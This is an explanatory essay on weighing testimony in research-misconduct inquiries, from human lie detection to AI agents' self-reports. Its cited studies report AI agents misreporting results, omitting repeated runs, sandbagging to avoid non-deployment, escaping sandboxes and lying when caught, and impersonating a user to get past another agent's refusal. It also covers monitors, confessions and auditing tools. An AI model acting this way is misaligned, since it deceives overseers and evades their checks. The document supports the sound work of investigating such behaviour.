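Harvard put Gino on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her remaining claims without a trial. He found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had acted dishonestly or without a reasonable basis (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). He did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

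Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider her contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she argues Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. Harvard is suing her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the accusations. It has also asked for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence. At the end of November the court had not ruled on either matter or entered a final judgment.

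### How well people detect lies

Experiments give committee members little reason to trust their ability to tell from someone's manner whether the person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, with no training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. At these rates, someone who heard 100 liars and 100 honest people would call 86 of them liars, and 39 of those 86 would be honest. People whose work involves detecting lies, such as police officers, did no better.

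Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, as an innocent scientist whose career depends on the interview would. Interviewers have no reliable sign of lying to look for instead. Timothy Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argued that small samples and selective publication have exaggerated the evidence for behavioural cues to deception.

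Most of these experiments involved lies with little at stake, and the judges usually had nothing to check the statements against. Their low accuracy therefore applies to judging a person's manner. A committee with the original files can check the person's statements against them.

### Holding back the evidence

A committee can make that comparison more informative by choosing when to reveal its evidence. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 police trainees each question one mock suspect. Some suspects had carried out a staged theft and lied about it, while others were innocent and told the truth. Half of the trainees had learnt to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given an account and answered questions about the points the evidence covered. These trainees judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), compared with 23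 of 41 (56.1%) for the untrained ones. They did better because the liars they questioned contradicted the evidence more often.

Suppose a microscope's log shows that nobody used it on 12 March, the date of a disputed image. If the committee starts by showing the log, a respondent who invented the image can say that the date is a typo or that they used another microscope. If the committee first asks how, where and when the respondent took the image, and whether anyone else was involved, the respondent has to commit to an account without knowing which details the committee can check.

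Luke, Hartwig and colleagues later taught the technique to experienced American officers, in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2016). The trained officers again judged more accurately than untrained ones, but their accuracy was well below 85%. Since Hartwig worked on both studies, this is not an independent replication. Both studies also used staged crimes with clear evidence, whereas a scientist may be asked about one of hundreds of files from years ago.

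Fairness limits the technique too. The respondent already knows the allegations and may have seen the sequestered records, so a misconduct committee cannot keep much secret. It can still choose the order of its questions. An honest person may misremember a date, so after the respondent has given an account, the committee should show the conflicting record and ask for an explanation before drawing any conclusion.

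### False confessions

Innocent people sometimes confess, so a confession does not remove the need for all this. Melissa Russano and colleagues studied false confessions in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), using an offence close to academic misconduct. Students worked on some problems with a partner and on others alone. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, asked some students for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. An experimenter then accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession.

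Without further pressure, 46% of the students who had given help confessed, and so did 6% of those who had not. When the experimenter played down the seriousness of the offence and offered a lenient deal, the figures rose to 87% and 43%. If half the accused are guilty, about 88% of confessions obtained without pressure would be true, but only about 67% of those obtained with both tactics. A dean who tells a postdoc that everybody cuts corners, and that an apology would end the matter quietly, is using much the same tactics.

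False evidence can even change what people believe about themselves. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. All were innocent, yet 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe they had done it, and 9% made up details to match. The effect was strongest when the students had been typing fast and a witness claimed to have seen them press the key. Researchers are similarly unsure of their actions when asked about a spreadsheet they edited in a hurry eight years earlier. A committee should never bluff about its evidence, and it should check any confession against the files, as the Dutch committees did.

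### What gives testimony its weight

A person's testimony is stronger evidence than a plausible story if the witness remembers the events, is the same person who took part in them and has something to lose by lying, and if other people saw the events independently. The same four conditions apply to an AI agent's account of its own work.

A witness who prepares by rereading the paper may repeat what it says instead of what they remember. The committee can ask what the witness remembers before showing any exhibits, and treat details that appear only afterwards with more caution. Stapel was unsure about his own list, which shows that even a willing witness may not remember everything.

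A committee can hold someone to their earlier statements because they remain the same person over time. Gino identified the Qualtrics file as her raw data and later argued that someone had altered it, so she has to account for both statements. For the same reason, a person's credibility on one subject affects their credibility on others. The Harvard committee wrote that Gino's insistence on the tampering theory made it doubt her statements more generally. That inference needs care, because an innocent person who doesn't know what happened can only guess, and may guess badly.

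Respondents and witnesses can lose their jobs and reputations if a committee catches them lying. But a guilty respondent also loses by telling the truth, so the committee has to consider whether each person stands to gain or lose by what they say. The three junior researchers at Tilburg depended on the department and had much to lose by accusing its star, which makes their account easier to believe. A co-author who blames someone else while under suspicion deserves less trust, because the accusation could protect them.

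Colleagues' accounts are most useful when they are independent and cover different parts of the same events. Suppose each of two witnesses has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about who entered the data. The chance that both are wrong is one in 25 if their errors are unrelated, but one in five if one witness is repeating what the other said. A committee should therefore interview witnesses separately, ask each one how they know, and find out whom they have already talked to about the case.

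## How accurate an AI agent's account of its own work is

Unlike a human witness, a language model does not retain memories of an experiment, because its parameters (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while an agent runs. If asked about the run later, the model can draw only on its training and the text it receives with the question. To weigh the answer, an investigator therefore has to find out what that text contained.

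### What the model has in front of it

Suppose an investigator asks the agent that reported 92% accuracy for a crashed experiment where the figure came from.

If the session is still open and the full transcript fits into the model's input, the model can find the error message and the step where it wrote "92%". Its answer is then based on the transcript, and the investigator can check it line by line.

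If the agent software has condensed the early steps into a summary that omits the crash, the model can find the crash only by reopening the log files. Otherwise it may attribute the figure to the final evaluation, because such figures usually come from there.

A copy of the model in a new session, without any files, knows nothing about the work except what the question tells it. It may admit this, or it may describe how such an experiment normally goes. If it is asked "Why did you ignore the memory error on Tuesday?", it may well repeat as fact that there was a memory error, that it happened on Tuesday and that the agent ignored it.

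The software also determines whether the model can still read its own earlier reasoning. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an official setup for ARC, a reasoning test, that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of removing it, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If someone had asked the model in the official setup why it made its last move, it would have had to guess from the move.

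Even a complete transcript does not fully explain why a model wrote what it did. The model produces each word through a very large calculation, and only the word appears in the transcript. If someone asks why it wrote "92%", the model can reread the transcript and compose a reason that fits, much as it could for another model's transcript. The reason sounds like a first-person recollection because the model learned from human writing, in which people explain what they did. It may still be correct, but its fluency is not evidence that it is.

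### Why the usual grounds for trusting a witness are weak

Human testimony carries weight because of the witness's memory, identity, stakes and independence. An agent has no memory of a run beyond its records. Some agents keep notes, but they have to read them like any other record. Questioning an agent before showing it any exhibits therefore achieves little, because it has no memory of the run to draw on. A copy that has seen the exhibits may simply repeat them.

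It can also be unclear which model did the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the two, describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable's safety filters can pass a conversation to an older model partway through. In Anthropic's tests, requests that the filters blocked as AI research went to Claude Opus 5. A research agent's transcript may therefore contain the work of two models, and the one that answers an inquiry's questions may not have made the disputed decision.

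Contradictions are less revealing for the same reason. If two copies of a model describe a run differently, at least one description is wrong, but neither copy has changed its account, as a person who gave both descriptions would have.

An agent has no job or reputation to lose if caught in a false statement, and the closest thing it has to an interest comes from training, in which graders reward some outputs over others. Early in one stage of its training, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of its longer coding sessions, though the prompts had not mentioned one. Anthropic does not think this usually led the model to exploit the grader. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people makes them report results too optimistically. If so, an agent's account of its own success deserves some of the caution given to testimony from a witness who benefits from it.

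Other agents on the same project are seldom independent witnesses. In Trehan and Chopra's project, Claude ran the experiments and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluated them, but its evaluations still repeated the optimism of Claude's written reports.

### Whether agents report what they did

The most recent evidence comes from a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model, and compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its method produced none.

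Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

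Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods that the models had drawn on, as their reasoning showed. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups were not directly untrue. An investigator who compared each reported score with its file might find no mismatch, because the write-ups were misleading in what they left out.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, the paper's method. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name.

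During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag sessions in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by several Claude models, the classifier flagged 0.59% of sessions for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Most of the improvement came early, since the other recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%.

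These rates are low, but a research project can involve many sessions. If each of 1,000 independent sessions had a 0.18% chance of producing a contradictory report, the chance of at least one would be about 83%. The true rate in research work could be higher or lower, because Anthropic measured training tasks and set the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. The classifier would probably also miss write-ups like those in Epoch's test, which misled readers without a plain contradiction.

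Anthropic looked for omissions in a separate audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one AI model probed the model under test and another scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task, but it scored about the same as other recent models for leaving out important facts and for failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work.

A third measure shows a much larger change. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries in a code-summary test were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. Even 4.6% is well above the fractions of a percent reported above. Quoting a single "honesty rate" for a model would therefore be misleading, because the figure depends heavily on the tasks and on what the graders count.

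### When the explanation contradicts the data

An agent can report its measurements correctly and still be wrong about what they mean. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice and asked them to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 7 of 28 runs, the data the agent presented supported its result, but its explanation contradicted those data or claimed more than they showed. Four of these cases were among the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and three were among the eight runs with two other models.

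Three of the agents made the same mistake. They calculated the fraction of each particle's light that arrived in the first 20–25% of the total time. At 10 metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper early burst. Eulig recomputed the same events with a fixed window of one nanosecond and found the opposite, 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Electrons had produced more light in total, including a few photons that arrived late and lengthened the total time, so most of the light fell into the first part of it. The agents had the data to check their result with a fixed window but did not do so.

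In another version of the task, the instructions misstated which particle would produce more early light. All five agents given these instructions checked the claim against their data and rejected it. One of the five then defended its preferred measure by citing a natural spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed 6.73. A committee that sees an agent correct one mistake should not assume that its next claim is sound.

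The rate of such errors is very uncertain because there were only 28 runs, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.6. An investigator can test the explanations in these cases without asking the agent anything. Eulig recommends checking whether the claimed pattern still holds under different conditions, such as at another distance. This check exposed every explanation that the agent had applied too broadly. To expose the other faulty explanations, someone who knew the correct measure had to redo the calculation.

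Trehan and Chopra describe cruder failures from 2025. One agent said it had validated its hypothesis when the experiment contained only a dummy reward signal, a placeholder for the quantity the system was supposed to learn from. In another case, an agent went on to test its hypothesis even though the comparison method was performing 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. The agents also described their work as the first of its kind, regardless of what they found.

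### Agents that report bad news

The same studies include honest reports. Two of Eulig's agents reported that the measures they had chosen failed at long range. Five others, which had received the correct measure in advance, all warned that it looked unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrived per event. The one paper that Trehan and Chopra's system completed reported that a plausible way to detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules did not work well. That paper was honest partly because people noticed faulty output that the agents had missed and toned down the draft's claims.

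Newer models also seem better at noticing when something is wrong with their tools. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which an agent must work out how a material conducts heat. The agent is given a simulator that may leave out real physics, but is not told this. When the simulator did leave out physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable answers at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning settings. An investigator should therefore find out which model and settings were used in a disputed run before applying any published result to it.

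The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, similarly judged that model considerably more honest than Opus 4.7, especially when it worked as an agent. But developers' tests may make their models look better than they are if the models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic linked a sense of being tested to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed behaviour, so nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount the scores.

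### Whether agents report why they did it

An agent's chain of thought seems to be better evidence of its reasons than a later answer, because the model writes it before it acts. In Epoch's test, it was more candid than the write-ups. It can also help expose misconduct in progress. Digital Applied summarises a test from the Fable 5 system card in which a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught all of its sabotage. When the model stopped narrating what it was doing, 9.2% of the sabotage went undetected.

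A model's reasoning text can omit the real cause of its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. The researchers looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In some cases, the models instead argued for the hinted answer, even when it was wrong.

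In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to use it almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an ordinary attempt at the question. The researchers knew to look for the loophole because they had put it there. An investigator usually doesn't know the cause in advance, and may have to re-run the agent with the suspected cause removed.

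*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, although it had not used that method.

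All these models are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports slightly more "unfaithful thinking" than for Opus 5 but less than for Mythos 5. The term is narrower here and means reasoning text that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output. The measure therefore compares the reasoning with the output and does not test whether either gives the real cause of the model's behavior. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best of the models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

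Sometimes the cause of a problem in an agent's work lies outside anything the agent can read. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, recounts that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's machine learning abilities with safeguards that it did not show to users. Its listed methods included steering vectors, which directly alter a model's internal activity. Anthropic reversed the decision after researchers criticised it. If a steering vector had weakened an agent's code, the transcript would not have shown the intervention. The agent could have blamed a difficult dataset or a software bug without intending to mislead, and only the provider's records would have shown what had happened.

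### Whether agents own up when challenged

Unlike an accused person, who usually loses something by admitting a mistake, an agent loses nothing, and it composes its reply from text that includes the accusation. In November 2026, when several users claimed that Claude was secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects, Breunig argued that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". Anthropic includes excessive contrition in its definition of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model can therefore admit to something it didn't do, like the innocent students who signed a confession to crashing a computer. An apology in conversation is different from the separate confession that developers have trained some models to write after a task.

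An admission is more useful when it leads to a record the investigator can check. If the agent replies that it typed the 92% into line 40 of the plotting script, the investigator can open the script. The agent could have got the line number by reading the script afterwards, but the investigator no longer has to rely on the agent's word.

Models have also defended themselves with false statements. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, in a discussion of Anthropic's system cards, describes an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, repeatedly tried to escape its sandbox when something blocked its task. The account of the incident is labelled "lied when caught". Mowshowitz also describes a case in which the model failed to do something and then made up reasons for not doing it. These incidents show that such behaviour occurs outside contrived tests, but not how often.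 More recently, Fable 5.1 broke out of an outside tester's sandbox in one of thousands of trials, and Anthropic noted that the model had not tried to hide its actions.

The best-known early example comes from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025. The OpenAI model had no tool for running code in the tests, but it claimed to have run programs, in some conversations on its own laptop. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave one and claimed to have tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying mistake.

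Transluce suggested several explanations, including one about the software around the model. That software removed the model's reasoning after each reply, so the model had no record to consult when a user asked how it had found the number. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models behave this way. But some agent software still discards reasoning, so an investigator should check for this before questioning an agent.

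### Telling error, confabulation and deception apart

A false account can be a plain error, as when an agent misreads a table. It can also be a confabulation, in which the model fills a gap in its information with an invented detail and presents it as fact. Or it can be deception, in which the model has the correct information but misstates or omits it in a way that serves to mislead. The false statement may be worded identically in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

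| Explanation | What the model's input contained when it wrote the false statement | Other evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong data, or correct data that the model misread | Similar mistakes that make results look worse; faulty code that runs without a warning |
| Confabulation | Nothing on the point | Invented details that serve no purpose, or that change whenever someone repeats the question |
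| Deception | The correct information | Reasoning about what a reader will believe; private notes that are more candid than the report |

Plain errors can be very hard for an agent to notice. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat tested the research system CMBAgent on 18 astrophysics tasks. When it had one attempt at a task, its main fault was writing valid code that calculated the wrong thing and returned a believable number. In longer studies, it often produced physically inconsistent results without diagnosing the problem. An agent that has not noticed an error will repeat it, and questioning the agent more forcefully will not help.

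Overconfident statements are harder to classify as accurate or inaccurate, because the answer may be right even though the stated confidence is false. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. An investigator should therefore give little weight to an agent's claim that it is certain.

Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 inside the company found cases that fit different rows of the table. All occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's monitored responses. In one case, the model had to count alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter, claiming that a user had written "well done Claude!", but it had made up both the message and the user's name. The invention had no obvious purpose, so confabulation is the most likely explanation.

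In another case, a second agent had refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 wrote in its reasoning that if it started a new session with the order as the opening prompt, the order might pass as the user's own. It then started a new agent, introduced itself by the user's name and claimed to have written the review. The user had typed only "post". A permission check blocked the command. The model had the correct information and described in its reasoning the effect the false identity would have. This is about as strong as evidence of deception gets without examining the model's internals.

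A third case could be either deception or error. Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before it could delete something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The false quotation helped it finish the task, which suggests deception. But the user had sent approval in different words, so the model may have garbled a real message. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the user's message, the model's reasoning at that step, and the exact text the model had received.

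The same doubt applies to the write-ups in Epoch's test, where Owen and Bye could not tell how far the write-ups reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The exaggerated novelty may partly reflect poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from biology exercises that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Poor judgement is a less convincing explanation for the repeated runs, because both transcripts show that the models had recognised the problem. It is unclear whether that recognition was still in the model's input when it wrote the report. If it was, forgetting cannot explain the omission, but if the software had already removed it, the model may have reported the best score with nothing in its input to show that the score came from repeated attempts.

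## Questioning an agent and the agents it worked with

Developers have tried to make a model's account of its own work more reliable by training it to report its faults. The best-known method is the confession, a separate report in which a model states whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method and reports a test of it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced.

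### How a model learns to confess

OpenAI's training adds a second exchange after the model's answer:

1. The model answers a request. In ordinary training, its reward for the answer depends on many things at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A system message, which comes from the software and not from the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether stated or implied. It explains whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
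4. A second model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty alone. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the doubts are all there.
5. This score affects only how the model learns to write confessions. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

ML Safety Newsletter reports that OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time and ordinary training otherwise.

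In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts were different. The labels could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model marked the instruction as not followed. There was no penalty for reporting this, because the confession could not reduce the reward for the letter.

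That removes the penalty for honesty, but a model could still try to fool the judge. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. In its example, a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training on the test results alone would favour the trick. If denying the trick would also fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more on average as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. It often should, because the model can point to the trick in the code, and the judge has to check only that fault instead of searching the whole program.

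### How often the model admits a fault

OpenAI reports a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all cases, including those without a violation, in which the model broke a rule and did not admit it. When the model broke a rule, the chance that it confessed averaged at least 74%, so it may have left about a quarter of its violations unreported, rather than 4.4%.

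Suppose 170 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. The model admits the violation in 126 of those runs (74%) and fails to admit it in the other 44 (4.4% of all runs). If it never confesses falsely, 874 runs contain no admission, and 44 of those, or about 5%, contain a violation.

An inquiry usually begins because somebody has found a problem, so violations may be far more common among the runs it examines. If 500 of the 1,000 runs contained a violation and the model admitted them at the same rate, it would admit 370 and fail to admit 130. A run without an admission would then have a 21% chance of containing a violation, which is lower than the original 50% but too high to clear the agent.

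The results also varied by type of misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations. In some tests of cheating on a task, the model reported nearly 90% of violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. For hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), the results across five evaluations were as follows:

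| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares add up to only 95.3%, so any rate calculated from them is approximate. They imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about one confession in five was false. A committee that accepted every confession would therefore have recorded many faults that never occurred.

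### Objections to relying on confessions

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess a violation, the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not recognised, rather than an attempt to mislead. How often agents recognise their own misconduct depends on the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding agents that broke a specification to pass tests, and found that nearly all of them showed in their reasoning that they recognised the conflict. In 34% of the cheating episodes, the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model.

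Machine learning experiments seem to be harder to judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in such tasks and collected 681 runs in which agents used them. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in only 59.3% of these runs. In 42.7% they identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Such an agent may describe exactly what it did and still report that it followed every instruction, so an investigator has to read the description as well as the agent's claim that it complied.

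The judge can also make mistakes. OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick it with false word counts in the answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is good evidence that confessions work for faults that are easy to demonstrate, but a model might still learn to conceal subtle ones. Suppose the judge would notice a concealed fault 1% of the time but misunderstand a true, complicated explanation 5% of the time. A model trained on that judge would get more reward by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the serious one. A developer can give the judge more computing power or penalise omissions heavily, but this only helps if the judge eventually finds the omission.

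It is also unclear whether honesty learned in training carries over to new situations, although OpenAI's evaluations did differ from the training tasks. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training and found that the trained model more often reported that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, and less often reported being unsure. The change could reflect more thorough checking as much as greater honesty, since the untrained model already confessed fairly well.

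On one type of test, the confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to the wrong answers but did not say it had given them to stay below the limit. An investigator who needs to know why an agent changed a result should expect the same difficulty. Barak and colleagues also note that a confession may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought sometimes can. In their tests, a monitor looking for the influence of a hint or bias often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought.

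ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could also lose their value if developers used them to train away the behaviour they reveal. Such training could favour models that behave badly and deny it, as well as models that behave well. An institution that wants to rely on confessions should therefore ask the provider whether it has used them this way.

### A small-scale reproduction

The blogger abhishuoza repeated the word-counting experiment on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Over 100 training steps, its confessions became more honest, although it still put false word counts in most of its answers. The honesty persisted when system messages said that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failed answers would count against the model. But when the message told the model always to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed. An investigator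 should therefore read the agent's standing instructions before questioning it.

The reproduction only partly supports OpenAI's result. Abhishuoza could not get the model to discover the trick on its own, so the prompt asked it to write a word count after each sentence. A program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the experiment did not test whether the model would still confess honestly if the judge could make mistakes.

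A side experiment by abhishuoza is more useful for questioning. Models that had received no confession training often misreported their word counts, but most of the errors disappeared when they had to number every word before confessing. The models had apparently failed to check their work rather than concealed what they knew.

### Other ways to train a model to report on itself

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a much simpler method on GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 factual questions and trained the model to answer each one once correctly and once falsely, and to say truthfully after each answer whether it was true. They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only one airline's flights, and told it to keep that goal secret.

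The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal when asked directly. The trained version nearly always admitted having one when it did, and falsely admitted it in at most 1% of cases when it did not. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. But it reported what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had done it. The secret goals were written in the system prompt, so a committee that has the prompt can read them there. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to goals a model picks up during training.

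They also gave the ordinary model's transcripts to the trained version and questioned that instead. It detected secret goals slightly less well and recovered noticeably fewer details, but still did far better than the ordinary model. An inquiry could therefore use a specially trained copy without changing the agent under investigation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds in this separation by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the model does its normal work. Training the persona therefore cannot change how the model behaves on the task.

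Introspection adapters are meant to reveal what habits a model acquired in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own papers, for example, might accidentally teach it to exaggerate results. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. One copy played down fire risks, and another added errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of the copies, made it describe its own behaviour. Finally, they trained the adapter further by rewarding accurate descriptions over invented ones.

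The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

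These descriptions are better as leads than as evidence, because the adapter often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. In a test on two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the adapter's responses mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. A mention was therefore only about twice as likely for a model that did underperform deliberately. On another model, trained to exploit its grader's biases in dozens of ways, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the aim that connected them.

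The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which most institutions will have only for open-weight models. It describes general tendencies, so even a correct report that a model tends to exaggerate accuracy cannot establish that it exaggerated the figure in a particular table.

### Putting questions to an ordinary agent

In most inquiries, investigators will have to question an agent that has had no special training. Before asking anything, they should save the session, then put each question to a separate copy so that one answer does not influence the next. Some of the techniques below have more evidence behind them than others.

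| Technique | Example | Has anyone tested it on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specifics | "Which file and line contain the 92%?" | Not directly, but making models count words before confessing reduced errors |
| Ask before revealing the evidence | "How did this run end?", before mentioning a crash | Apparently not |
| Repeat the question | Ask it in ten copies of the session | Yes, as part of a larger method |
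| Vary the wording | Offer a choice of statements, then ask for details | Yes, mainly on specially trained models |
| Check for mere agreement | Ask about a fault that did not occur | Partly, in tests of lie detectors and leading prompts |

Investigators need to ask specific questions because agents leave much out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts with records of their sessions and found that the accounts mentioned about one action in eleven. An investigator can go through the log and ask about each deletion, failed run or change to the data. If the agent cites a file or line that doesn't exist, the answer is false even if it sounds reasonable.

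Questions should concern the run, not the agent's general habits. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose "explicit admission" as their usual way of handling mistakes in 96.4% of responses, but did so only 22.9% of the time in actual tasks. It is also better to ask what a piece of code does than whether the agent cheated. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that a small model could identify certain methods as cheating in general, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

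An agent has no memory of the run, so an investigator who questions it before revealing the evidence still has to give it the full transcript. The investigator should withhold the suspicion and anything learned elsewhere, such as the result of an audit. Asking "Why did you hide the crash?" tells the agent about both the crash and the suspicion. If the investigator starts with "List every run and how it ended" and the agent mentions the crash, it must have found the crash in the transcript or guessed, and the investigator can check which.

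Repeating the questions helps to filter out false details that appear at random in a model's answers. Li and colleagues asked each set of questions ten times and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the answers. But a model may misread a table the same way every time, so an answer can be stable across all ten repetitions and still be wrong.

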